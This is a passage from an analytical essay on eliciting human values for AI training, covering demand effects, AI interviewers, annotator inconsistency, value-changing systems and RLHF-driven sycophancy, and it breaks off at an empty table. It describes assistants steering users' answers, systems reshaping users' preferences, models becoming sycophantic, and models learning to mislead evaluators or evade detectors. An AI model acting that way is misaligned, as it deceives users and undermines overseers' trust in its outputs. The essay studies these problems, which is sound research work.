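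Later work points the same way. In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (2025), researchers told some of the 2,254 participants, chosen at random, the expected result. They saw no evidence that this changed how people acted in a money-sharing game, judged a moral dilemma or felt about a group. *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference* considers a dishonest researcher who asks one group for high answers and the comparison group for low ones. Even this did not hide or reverse any of four classic effects, though with large online samples it could produce an effect where none existed. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026) reviews this evidence and concludes that the potential impact is limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with it.

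A less comforting explanation is that many participants never took in the hint. The blog post *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019) attributes this view to a researcher named Sood. Mummolo and Peterson's own data offer some support for it. About a third of respondents picked the right hypothesis from a list without any help, and in the first experiments, stating it explicitly raised that share by only 14 to 19 percentage points. In the nationally representative panel that de Quidt and colleagues used, around 65% of participants missed an instruction hidden in a paragraph of text, and those who spotted it responded significantly more to the researchers' wishes. A novelist discussing her own book with an assistant is presumably paying closer attention than a typical panel member, so the published averages may understate how much she would change her answers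 to please the assistant.

### Answers that affect a decision

The stakes in these experiments were also tiny. According to a World Bank blog post on the bounding study, participants were dividing a dollar, never met the researchers and had no reason to think that their answers would affect what they received later. Families in a cash-transfer programme, by contrast, may have received life-changing sums, met the officials several times and come to suspect that their answers will decide whether they are eligible next year. In one study mentioned in the post, respondents overstated school attendance, and the overstatement was greater among people who had not received the money, perhaps because they hoped to qualify. In another, firms that had taken part in a business programme overstated their employment to the government.

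These respondents care what the questioner will do, and may not care what it hopes to hear. In Carson and Groves's terms, the survey is consequential for them, and whether they answer honestly depends on how the question links answers to outcomes.

A town might ask residents whether to build a park that would add $50 to every household's tax bill. A resident who values the park at $80 would gain $30 if it were built, so her best answer is yes. One who values it at $30 would lose $20, so his best answer is no. Honesty is best for both if they expect each "yes" to make the park more likely and everyone to pay if the town builds it. But if the town asks how much the park is worth to them, the first resident has a reason to name an enormous figure, since she will pay $50 whatever figure she names. If she expects a bill for the amount she names, she has a reason to name a low figure.

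Respondents can gain very little from answering honestly, even when honesty is their best option. If the first resident has one chance in 10,000 of changing the decision, answering correctly is worth 0.3 cents to her. That is hardly enough to make her reread the question, let alone work out how much she values a park. If the survey affects nothing, she doesn't have even this small incentive to think before answering.

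Users of an AI assistant usually see the consequences of their answers immediately. This gives them a reason to say what they want, but also to learn which answers get the best service. A user who thinks an assistant gives doctors fuller medical information may claim to be a doctor.

### A questioner that learns which wording works

The bounds hold only if the questioner's ordinary influence is no stronger than the influence the researchers add. This is plausible for a printed questionnaire, because a sentence that states what the researchers expect is probably a clearer signal than anything in the layout or choice of words.

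Even in conventional experiments, participants' guesses about what the researchers want may affect results as much as the conditions being studied. De Quidt and colleagues compared their results with five earlier studies of people dividing money, which had varied the participants' anonymity or the presence of a foreigner. These changes reduced giving by about 21% on average. Participants who read that the researchers expected low giving gave 17% less than those who read the opposite, and directly asking participants to give less or more produced a gap of 42%. Stating an expectation therefore had roughly the same effect as the average change in the earlier studies, but two of the five found larger effects, close to that of the direct request. The comparison is only suggestive because anonymity may also affect generosity for reasons unrelated to pleasing anyone.

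Orne suspected that the most powerful cues convey the experimenter's purpose "effectively but not obviously", because people who are fully aware of what the experimenter wants may overcorrect in trying to be honest. De Quidt and colleagues found little sign of such overcorrection. When participants did a task once and then repeated it after a direct request, about 65% moved in the requested direction, 30% did not move and 5% moved the other way. This shows that open requests work, but not that they work better than subtle ones.

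An assistant that keeps whichever wording gets the best results is a much harder case. Suppose it tries 1,000 ways of asking users whether they want flattery. Most wordings make almost no difference, and the effects follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, measured on the same scale as the average gap of 0.13 between the two announcements. By trying each wording on 1,000 users, the assistant could find one that shifts the average answer by about 0.3. A researcher who sampled a few wordings at random would conclude that wording hardly matters.

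The assistant can also choose a different wording for each person. One user may respond to a remark about what most writers prefer, and another to a worried question about whether the last comments were too harsh. The bounding method can miss this influence entirely because it compares averages. If the assistant pushed half its users' answers up ten points and the other half's down ten points, every answer would be wrong but the average would not change.

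Some of the assistant's influence may not depend on the user's desire to please anyone. If the assistant shows a poor sample of blunt advice, a user who isn't trying to please it may still choose flattery. Telling her that the company expects her to say "blunt" doesn't correct the sample, and the model behind the bounds assumes that such announcements change nothing else.

For these reasons, the assumption is likely to fail for a system selected in training for the answers it gets, at least if the benchmark is a single sentence written by a researcher. A fairer benchmark would use two copies of the system, trained with equal effort, one to get high answers and the other to get low ones. The bounds might then be valid but too wide to show much about what users value.

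Human questioners who want a particular answer sometimes restrain themselves. Orne mentions work by the psychologist Robert Rosenthal in which paying experimenters for "good results" greatly reduced the bias they introduced, possibly because the payment made them too conscious of their own wishes. Training a model on the answers it obtains does not produce this restraint, because the training makes the wording that got the desired answers more likely.

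### Interviews led by AI

An AI interviewer might reduce the problem, since the respondent has no person to impress. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (Tirumala, Jain and colleagues, 2025) cites years of research suggesting that people are more candid about sensitive topics in automated surveys than with human interviewers. It also cites a study in which a more conversational chatbot drew out more personal information but slightly increased social desirability bias. People may try harder to impress a machine when it seems more human. The paper argues about when to use such interviewers but reports no new test of them, and three of its four authors work for a company, VKL Research.

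In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) had a voice system interview 15 students about their use of AI, and a researcher then asked the students about the experience. Five said they felt more comfortable or more willing to share because nobody was judging them. Others felt less need to go into depth, and the bot asked for an example or more detail in only 4.9% of its turns. Removing the human listener may therefore make respondents more candid but lead them to put less effort into their answers.

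In a larger study, *AI Conversational Interviewing*, Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026) analysed interviews about migration policy with 571 people in Germany. Respondents who spoke their answers produced about twice as many words as those who typed, in shorter and simpler sentences. On average, they rated the interviewer above the midpoint of the scale for impartiality, politeness and clarity. But these ratings come only from people who finished, and many of those assigned to speak dropped out.

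A rating for impartiality measures how impartial the interviewer seemed to respondents, who cannot easily tell whether a different follow-up question would have led them to a different answer. Wuttke and colleagues instructed their system to stay neutral and not to steer, but the comparisons they report are between speaking, typing and a free choice of the two, so these do not show whether the system stayed neutral.

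One reason for doubt is that Zhang and colleagues' bot often praised the substance of an answer as well as the effort behind it. When a student suggested that companies might use AI to generate data and train new staff, the bot replied that this could speed up learning and "even improve accuracy in certain fields", a claim he hadn't made. One participant said the bot had "spun its own, I guess, bias". The researchers did not test whether such remarks changed what participants said next, and no AI-interview study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured steering directly. Doing so would require randomly assigning people to interviewers with opposite leanings and comparing their answers.

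Even a neutral interview can fail to reveal what a person values. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) had an AI system interview 46 adults for about an hour each. The system asked ten questions about areas of their lives, then three to five more based on their answers. The participants then responded to 25 dilemmas in which values conflict, and a language model tried to predict their choices from the transcripts.

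The model scored 40.0% with the full transcript and 39.2% with no information about the person. Guessing the most common answer among the other participants scored 40.7%. The sample is small, but large enough to make a gain of more than about three points unlikely. Tailored follow-up questions did no better than four fixed ones. However, adding the tailored follow-ups raised the model's success at guessing a participant's self-reported personality type from 33% to 54%. A system might therefore learn from an interview how to approach someone but not what she would choose.

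A better predictor would probably not have helped much. A second AI model examined the wrong predictions on 17 of the dilemmas, and in 85% of cases it found nothing in the transcript that favoured the person's actual choice over the alternatives. People had described their fears, principles and ways of coping in general terms, which rarely show what someone will do when two principles conflict. Some participants may also not have decided what they would do until they read the dilemma, in which case no earlier interview could have uncovered their choice.

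Su and colleagues did not measure steering either. Every participant spoke to the interviewer before facing the dilemmas. The researchers acknowledge that this may have influenced the choices, but they cannot tell how much without a group that skipped the interview. They suggest that interviewers ask about specific conflicts in a person's past, such as a time when she had to break one promise to keep another. Their fixed questions already did this to some extent, and the predictions did not improve.

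## Questions that form or change the values they ask about

Paying for honest answers helps only if the respondent already knows what she values. Someone who makes up her mind as she reads the question can answer sincerely and still give a different answer the next day or if the question is worded differently. Sometimes she continues to want what the question led her to say even after the conversation ends.

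### Defending a choice nobody made

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how firmly annotators hold the preferences that companies use to train models. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI replies and picked the better one in each pair. For ten of the pairs, a second page then showed them a reply, presented as the one they had picked, and asked them to explain their choice. On four of these pages, Wu secretly showed the reply they had not picked.

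Participants objected in 9% of the 200 swapped trials, and 39 of the 50 never objected. One participant had picked a reply that traced Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. The reply swapped in for it wrongly called Lucifer itself a planet, but the participant praised it as specific and accurate. Psychologists call this failure to notice a swap choice blindness. In the original experiments, which used photographs of faces, people missed 87% of swaps. People seem to keep better track of their moral opinions, but they still missed between half and two-thirds of the changes when a survey reversed their stated positions.

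Forty percent of Wu's participants showed some sign of awareness, and nine who had never objected described the trick when asked about it in a questionnaire afterwards. Forgetting probably also explains part of the result, since a person can have a good reason to prefer one of two unfamiliar paragraphs but forget a moment later which one they preferred.

Wu's participants had also made their choice before the swap, so the 91% does not estimate how many training labels are wrong. It is better evidence that people's explanations may be unreliable. A company that asks annotators to justify their choices, hoping to weed out careless ones, may receive fluent reasons for choices the annotators never made. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance, which is a more direct sign that the labels may be unreliable.

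Wu tested how many bad labels a reward model can tolerate by reversing a random share of about 160,000 comparisons from the same public dataset and training models on the result. Wu then measured the margin, the number of points by which a model scores the preferred reply above the other. Reversing 16% of the labels halved the average margin in a small model, and reversing 33% halved it in a larger one. But reversing 10% of the labels lowered accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model scores the preferred reply higher, by less than one percentage point.

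The Bradley–Terry formula shows how this can happen. Suppose annotators prefer reply A to reply B 90% of the time, which gives A a lead of ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.2 points. Reversing a random 16% of the labels leaves A with 0.9 × 0.84 + 0.1 × 0.16 = 77% of the recorded choices and shrinks its lead to ln(0.77/0.23), or 1.2 points. A still leads, so a model that learns these figures is as accurate as before, but training now favours A much less strongly. Accuracy collapses only as the share of reversed labels approaches one-half.

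Random reversals may also understate the damage. When Wu reversed only the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the signal almost disappeared, but reversing the 30% with the largest margins left most of it intact. Annotators are presumably most likely to make up an answer on the spot when the choice is close.

Replacing annotators with language models creates other problems. Wu calmly told fifteen models that they had chosen the reply they had rejected. Nine almost always corrected the error, but some models could do so only by rereading their own reasons. Without those reasons in the conversation, one model accepted the false claim 52% of the time, up from 1.5%. When Wu instead described the choice correctly but insisted that the other reply was much better, the median model gave in 91% of the time.

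### Annotators who contradict themselves

A simpler way to test whether someone holds an opinion is to ask them the same question twice. Ghafouri and colleagues searched two public datasets for people who rated identical or very similar items more than once on a 100-point scale. One annotator rated the same exchange, in which a user types "Hello" and the model offers to help, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

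Ghafouri and colleagues place answers on a spectrum from no opinion at all to settled preference. Ratings of the greeting belong at the no-opinion end, because there is little in it to have an opinion about. The middle holds opinions that people put together from whatever seems relevant at the time. One annotator gave a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 points and later 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Settled preferences stay the same over time and under different wordings, and they predict what the person does.

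In 44 cases, someone's rating of an identical exchange changed by at least 15 points. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 57% of these cases as no opinion and 32% as opinions formed on the spot, and attributed most of the rest to confusion about the task. These shares describe only people who contradicted themselves, not annotators in general. Wording also affected ratings. One person gave the highest possible harm rating to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and the lowest to an equivalent request worded differently.

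Such errors didn't cancel out, so they matter even in a large dataset. Annotators who were more consistent than the median rated requests about 13 points more harmful than the others did. This is why removing the least consistent annotators flipped so many majority verdicts on harm.

The new verdicts are not necessarily better. Somebody who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to contradict herself, so a consistency filter may favour severe judges for reasons unrelated to how well they know their own minds. The filter also passes an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting", even if the company meant "informative". Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve the trained model.

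Filtering can also remove people who have changed their minds for good reasons. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) analysed the answers of 404 people who repeatedly decided which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each person took part in three to five sessions over up to two weeks, and six of the cases came up twice in every session. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated case between 6% and 20% of the time, and they did so more often when each patient had several points in their favour.

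Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow changes that come from reflection or experience and ignore those that come from tiredness or distraction. The answers alone rarely show the cause. Some participants considered fewer factors as the sessions went on, perhaps because they had worked out what mattered to them or perhaps because they had become bored.

### Helping people to answer

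If people construct their answers from whatever is available when they are asked, a questioner might help by giving them better material. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues note in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that a learning algorithm has to assume something about how people turn values into choices. Suppose two people who value money equally compare a lottery winner with someone who sensibly never bought a ticket. One prefers the winner's outcome, and the other prefers the non-buyer's decision. An algorithm that assumes everyone judges outcomes will infer the second person's values incorrectly.

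Participants compared routes taken by a delivery vehicle in a simple game. The researchers first taught them the scoring, in which each move loses a point, a coin earns one and reaching the destination earns 50. The researchers then tried to get them to judge routes by a particular standard, such as the points collected along the way or the quality of the decisions.

Showing participants the relevant figure for each path brought their choices closer to whichever standard was intended. Training them to calculate the figure themselves also worked, although those who learned the harder calculation, for judging decisions, did not apply it in a new game, possibly because they were tired. Changing only the question had a weaker effect. Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes", rather than which path people preferred, shifted choices significantly, but asking which reflected "better decision-making"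 did not. In a version of the game that involved chance, a question designed to promote one standard significantly shifted choices towards a different one. The training and wording experiments had only nine or ten people per group, so their results are weak evidence of how large such effects usually are.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues intend these methods to change how people express their values, not the values themselves. They could measure success because they had given everyone the same goal. In most conditions, algorithms that learned from the altered choices recovered that goal more reliably.

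Nobody can make the same check on the novelist. If a company trained users to judge comments by how much they would improve the next draft, more users would probably ask for blunt advice. The training would help a user who wants a better draft but has been reacting to the tone. But a user who mainly wants the courage to finish would no longer give her own answer, because she would be applying the company's standard.

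One sign that an aid helps people is that it leads those with different aims to different answers. If the company shows how each kind of comment tends to affect a writer's draft and her morale, both users can use the information. An aid that moves everyone towards one answer may still be valuable, because it may correct a mistake they shared, but their new agreement is poor evidence that they held that view before.

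### Telling people what they value

Uninformative feedback makes a cleaner test, because it cannot help anyone to answer. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Chan, Doyle and colleagues (2020) told people what they supposedly cared about when deciding who should receive a kidney. The researchers said this feedback was an AI system's assessment, but they had picked it at random.

In one study of 322 people, some participants read that they cared more about a patient's life expectancy than about how many children depended on the patient. Others read the opposite, and a control group received no feedback. Everyone then made 20 choices between a patient who would live longer and one who had more dependents. People told that they cared more about life expectancy chose the longer-lived patient 56% of the time, compared with 45% in the control group, a difference just short of the usual threshold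 for statistical significance (p = 0.056). Telling people that they cared more about dependents had no detectable effect.

A further study with 369 participants found an even weaker effect for AI. Feedback from AI about life expectancy raised the share from 40% to 45%, which could easily be due to chance. When the same feedback came from "expert psychologists", the share was 60%, and this difference was highly significant. The evidence that people adopt values an AI system attributes to them is weak, at least for a one-line message from an unfamiliar system in 2020. Even the psychologists' influence may have been partly a demand effect.

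In the earliest study, people received feedback after making ten similar choices, and it had no effect. This suggests that people may be easiest to sway before they have worked out an approach, although the simpler cases in that study may also explain the result. If so, an assistant would be more likely to sway the novelist by remarking "you seem to prefer encouragement" before she has thought about the matter. She would also have more reason to believe the remark if the assistant had months of her conversations to draw on.

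Neither Chan and colleagues nor Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested whether the effects they found lasted, but research on choice blindness suggests that some such effects do. Wu cites experiments in which secretly swapping the faces people had chosen changed their later preferences, and in which secretly reversing people's answers to a political survey shifted how they intended to vote. Chan and colleagues mention another experiment, in which people's false beliefs about their own opinions lasted longer when they had explained the opinion they supposedly held. Asking for reasons to check an answer can therefore also help entrench it.

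### Initial, current and final values

If a question can change the person who answers it, a system built to serve her needs a rule for which of her values to serve. Carroll and colleagues model this with a formula, called a reward function, that scores the system's actions depending on the person's state of mind. Those actions can change her state of mind and therefore the scores. In riggable learning, an agent steers its conclusion about what someone wants. In Carroll and colleagues' model, the conclusion may be correct at every moment, because the person really has changed.

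In the main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone at each step. Bob initially gives 10 points to each step at which it leaves him alone and −100 to each step at which it shows him conspiracy theories. But seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives 100 points to being shown more and −100 to being left alone. The totals over three steps therefore depend on whether they are calculated using Bob's initial values or his later ones.

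| Whose values count | Leave Bob alone | Show him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob at the start | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 |
| Bob at each step | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| Bob at the end | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 |

A system that maximises the score by Bob's current or final values will convert him. By his current values, converting him scores higher only in the longer run. Over two steps, conversion scores 0 and leaving him alone scores 20, so a system that plans only two steps ahead has no reason to convert him. But limiting how far systems plan does not solve the problem in general. Clickbait pleases a user immediately, and only a system that looks further ahead will account for the user's later loss of trust.

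Judging by initial values protects Bob, but Carroll and colleagues give a second example with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she gives 10 points to being left alone and −100 to a nudge. Once energised, she gives −100 points to being left alone and 100 to a nudge. By her initial values, the trainer should leave her on the couch indefinitely, though many people would want it to nudge her.

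Any rule that considers only these numbers must treat Bob and Diana alike, so it cannot be right in both cases if converting Bob is wrong and nudging Diana is right. One could reply that the trainer should respect Diana's refusal, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that nudging her may be paternalistic. One could also reply that the numbers omit whatever makes the two cases different. Carroll and colleagues accept this too, but doubt that designers could elicit everything relevant and turn it into correct scores.

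A system that judges by people's initial values can also trap them. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his values, the system will keep him one, and will convert him back if he loses interest. Judging by initial values does not always prevent influence either. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that serves his initial ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there while he is miserable.

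Developers can adopt one of these standards without meaning to. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems trained on clicks come closest to serving current values, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. They consider standard RLHF closer to serving final values, because an annotator judges a reply after reading it, by which time it may have persuaded her.

### Which changes are legitimate

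A cautious position is that a system should serve the values a person would have developed without it. Penalties on preference shifts rest on a similar idea. This position rules out converting Bob, but also nudging Diana. A therapist would be of little use if clients changed no more than they would have without therapy. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, add that values formed without any AI may reflect addiction or discrimination, so a change is not healthy just because no AI caused it. They also point out that schools and public-health campaigns set out to change what people want, so intent to influence someone is not enough to make the result wrong.

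Carroll and colleagues propose a unanimity rule: the system may act only in ways that every version of the person, before or after the change, considers at least as good as doing nothing. Any version can therefore veto a change. A language course would pass if both the beginner and the fluent speaker were glad of it. Bob's original self values conversion at −300 and inaction at 30, so the system must leave him alone. But tired Diana has the same veto, so the trainer can never nudge her.

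Others appeal to a better-informed self. In 2004, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed aiming for what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Better-informed Bob would presumably reject the conspiracy theories, but nobody can interview him, so someone has to predict what he would say. That prediction depends on what the predictor counts as being better informed.

Keswani and colleagues look instead at what caused the change, and trust changes from reflection and experience more than changes from fatigue. This works well for people who reconsider a kidney case over two weeks, but less well for Bob, who may have spent months reading and thinking about conspiracy theories. Reflection is weaker evidence of a legitimate change when the system chose the material he reflected on.

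Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people help one another acceptably well without having solved this problem. But a friend who helps Bob is not usually rewarded when Bob changes his mind.

### Preferences about preferences

People also have meta-preferences, which are preferences about what to want. A smoker may crave cigarettes and wish that he didn't. Tired Diana may dislike every nudge but still wish she enjoyed exercise, while Bob has no wish to become a conspiracy theorist. Meta-preferences could therefore distinguish Diana's case from Bob's, which the scores could not do. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model has no explicit way to express them.

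Kanwal and Tran centre their proposal on meta-preferences. The system tries to improve a person's well-being, as best it can estimate it, within five limits. It must not bring her everyday wants into lasting conflict with her deeper values or make the factual beliefs behind her preferences less accurate. Her preferences must not move too far or too fast compared with some baseline, and she must approve of the outcome in retrospect. When the system is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

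These need to be limits that no gain can outweigh, because a system that plans far enough ahead can outweigh a penalty. Suppose Bob objects to conversion so strongly that it loses a further 200 points, once, when it happens. Judged by his current values over three steps, conversion now scores −100 and leaving him alone still scores 30. Over *T* steps, conversion scores 100*T* − 400 and leaving him alone scores 10*T*, so conversion scores higher if the system plans five or more steps ahead.

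The limit on false beliefs works well in Bob's and Diana's cases, as long as the system doesn't control what counts as accurate. Conspiracy theories make Bob's beliefs less accurate, but a nudge to exercise doesn't have that effect on Diana's.

The requirement of later approval does not protect Bob, because Kanwal and Tran define it by the values a person holds at the end, when he is glad of the change. The novelist who has come to need praise would approve too. If she has stopped caring whether she writes well, the limit on inner conflict no longer protects her either, because her wish for praise no longer conflicts with anything. She need not hold a false belief, since she may know that the praise is exaggerated and want it anyway.

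A cap on how far the novelist's preferences may move would offer some protection, but would also block changes she might welcome. Its effect depends on its size and baseline, and someone else chooses both. Kanwal and Tran suggest that a human tutor could serve as the baseline for an educational system. The equivalent for a writing assistant might be a human editor, but editors vary widely in how much they flatter.

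Kanwal and Tran call all five limits meta-preferences, but they did not get them by asking people. They describe the limits as one possible set, based on evidence about how preferences work and on their own normative choices. A company that adopted the limits would be applying a view, possibly a good one, of how people ought to change, rather than deferring to its users.

Asking users what they would like to want would be closer to the original idea, but it is another elicitation with the same weaknesses. Many people have probably never considered the question and would form an answer on the spot. An assistant that gains from the novelist's need for praise could also first persuade her that there is nothing wrong with needing it, so that she would have no objection for the limit to enforce. The designer would have to decide whether her initial, current or final meta-preferences count, which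 is the same choice that meta-preferences were supposed to settle. Asking what she would like her meta-preferences to be would raise the same problem again.

Designers could stop this regress by relying on an answer recorded before the assistant had any influence, much as a fixed default question stops an agent from rigging what it learns. If the novelist said on the first day that she never wanted to depend on praise, the assistant could not change that record by praising her. But she could not change it either, even for good reasons. She might only face some unwelcome criticism as a result, but a user who said on the first day that he never wanted to doubt his political party would also be held to that answer.

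## What models learn from annotators' judgments

When Wu reversed labels at random, the reward model's preferences grew weaker but did not shift towards any particular kind of reply. But if annotators share a slight bias towards replies that agree with the user, training can produce a model that agrees almost every time.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia work out when training on human preferences makes a model more sycophantic. In one of their examples, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds that she thinks it can. The model can endorse her mistake or correct it.

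### How training enlarges a bias

Before RLHF, the model has some probability π(*y*) of giving each possible reply *y*. RLHF then looks for a model whose replies score highly but which stays close to the initial model. In an idealised version with unlimited data, the best balance between these aims is

new probability of *y* = π(*y*) × e^(*βr*(*y*)) / *Z*

Here *r*(*y*) is the reward model's score for the reply. The optimisation strength *β* is higher when training puts more weight on the score. *Z* is the average of e^(*βr*) over the initial model's replies, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one.

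Suppose the initial model endorses the user's mistake in 40% of its replies and corrects it in the rest. Endorsing earns a reward of 1, correcting earns 0, and *β* is 1. Endorsements then have a weight of 0.4 × e, or about 1.09, and corrections keep their weight of 0.6, so endorsements make up 1.09/1.69, or about 64%, of the trained model's replies. The share rises to 83% at strength 2 and 93% at strength 3.

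Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of this result. For any feature *g* of a reply,

average *g* after training − average *g* before = Cov(*g*, e^(*βr*)) / *Z*

Cov is the covariance, calculated here over the initial model's replies. It is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. If *g* is 1 for an endorsement and 0 for a correction, the covariance is 0.4 × 0.6 × (2.72 − 1) = 0.41. Dividing by 1.69 gives the same rise of 24 percentage points. Training therefore makes a feature more common when the initial model's replies with that feature tend to have a higher weight e^(*βr*). This also applies to length, confidence or a warm tone, whether or not anyone meant to reward them.

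The factor, here 0.4 × 0.6, is largest when the initial model is undecided. Shapira and colleagues infer that a model confident of the facts will hardly become more sycophantic, but this depends on the strength of the optimisation. If the initial model endorses the mistake only 1% of the time, optimisation of strength 1 raises that share to 2.7%, while strength 5 raises it to 60%.

### From annotators' choices to rewards

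Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward gap of one point means that annotators prefer the endorsement 73% of the time, which is a strong bias. If they prefer it only 55% of the time, the gap is ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.2 points. With that gap, if the initial model endorses the mistake in 40% of replies, the trained model does so in 45% at strength 1, 65% at strength 5 and 97% at strength 20. If the initial model had endorsed the mistake in half its replies, strength 1 would have reproduced the annotators' 55%, and any higher strength would have produced a higher rate.

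In general, Shapira and colleagues measure annotators' bias on a prompt as

*B* = average of ln(*P*/(1 − *P*))

where *P* is the probability that annotators prefer a particular endorsement to a particular correction. If annotators' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, *B* equals the gap between the average scores of endorsements and corrections. If the choices don't fit, a large enough *B* still guarantees that endorsements score higher on average. For example, suppose the reward model's predictions are off by two percentage points on average, and all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90%. A bias above 0.22 is then enough, which corresponds to annotators preferring endorsements about 55.5% of the time.

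When optimisation is weak, the average score gap between endorsements and corrections determines whether endorsements become more or less common, but stronger optimisation can have the opposite effect. Suppose four-fifths of the initial model's endorsements are tactful and annotators prefer these to a correction 70% of the time. The rest are crude, and annotators prefer them only 2% of the time. Tactful endorsements score 0.85 points above corrections and crude ones 3.9 points below, so the average endorsement scores slightly worse than a correction. Very weak optimisation therefore makes endorsements a little rarer, but at strength 1 they rise from 40% to 55% of replies, because the tactful ones gain far more share than the crude ones lose. Crude endorsements fall from 8% of replies to about 0.1%, so a developer who looked only for obvious flattery would wrongly think that training had eliminated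 the problem.

Annotators may favour a reply that endorses the user's view because it sounds supportive, or because the annotators share the user's mistake. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues found such a bias in comparisons that Anthropic had collected for training. Evaluators were more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's beliefs, and optimising for a reward model's score sometimes sacrificed truth for agreement.

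Balancing the data between political sides would not remove annotators' bias toward replies that agree with the user, because an annotator can favour agreement both with a user who thinks a policy has failed and with one who thinks it has succeeded. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies, since she is likely to hold the views expressed in it. They did not test this, but if true, it would matter for models trained on users' own ratings.

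### How often reward models favour agreement

To find out how common such gaps are, Shapira and colleagues took questions from existing factual tests and added pressure from the user, who either suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 endorsements and 64 corrections, then scored all 128 with publicly available reward models trained on human comparisons.

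The endorsements had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The share was similar for three reward models, although the largest was more than ten times the size of the smallest. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged the model's answer than when she suggested one.

They then checked whether the gap predicts the effect of optimisation, using best-of-*N* selection, in which a model writes *N* replies and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. A larger *N* made the selected reply more likely to be sycophantic on prompts where endorsements had scored higher, and less likely on the other prompts. The model was also more sycophantic after RLHF than before it.

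Best-of-*N* selection can amplify a tiny bias in the scores because it uses only their order. Suppose a model endorses a mistake in 40% of its replies and corrects it in the rest, and every endorsement scores slightly higher than every correction. The best of five replies is then a correction only if all five are corrections, so the selected reply endorses the mistake 1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 92% of the time.

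These experiments are stronger evidence for the predicted direction of the effect than for how common the problem is. The instructions for writing endorsements may have produced a more encouraging style, which reward models could score higher regardless of content. Not every prompt contained a factual mistake. In one, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue. On most prompts, the reward models scored the correction higher, so optimisation should have made the model more truthful on those prompts.

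### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty *λ* from the score of any reply that endorses a false belief. They look for the model closest to the one ordinary RLHF would produce, among those that endorse a mistake no more often than the initial model did. The penalty that achieves this is

*λ* = (1/*β*) × ln(*m*₁/*m*₀)

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Here *m*₁ is the average of e^(*βr*) over the initial model's endorsements and *m*₀ is the average over its corrections. In the first example, *m*₁ is e and *m*₀ is 1, so the penalty is one point. This cancels the reward for endorsing and returns the share of endorsements to 40%.

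The penalty leaves the ranking within each group unchanged, so the model can still learn to write clearer corrections, but it can also learn to write more persuasive endorsements. In the example with tactful and crude endorsements, a penalty of 0.63 points holds the overall share of endorsements at 40%, but nearly all of those that remain are tactful. The model would endorse the user's mistake as often as before training, in words that annotators had found more convincing.

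The company also has to know which prompts contain a false belief and which replies endorse it. A reply can endorse a belief implicitly, for example by mentioning only the evidence on the user's side. Training against an imperfect detector can teach the model to endorse beliefs in ways the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, but they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-*N* selection.

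The method is harder to apply to values. If the novelist says she thinks her chapter is finished, no answer key shows whether the model is wrong to agree. A company could penalise all agreement, but that would also penalise the model for agreeing with writers who are right.

### Evaluators who accept wrong answers

The theory predicts that training will favour whatever mistakes annotators approve of, including ones unrelated to the user's beliefs. The best-known test on people is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024; published at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2025), which measured whether a model's wrong answers became more convincing.

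The study used two tasks. In the first, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second task, a model wrote a short program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, during which they could write tests and run the program. Evaluators did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF, and none judged the same question twice.

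The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model imitated people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other was trained on general comparisons of chatbot replies. For programming, the researchers had too few human judgments to fit a reward model. They had noticed that evaluators wrote only two or three simple tests per program, so they instead rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem.

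Wen and colleagues found that training a model raised evaluators' approval of its answers by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved the answers. In cases where the model was wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted far more of the wrong answers it gave after training.

| Task | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
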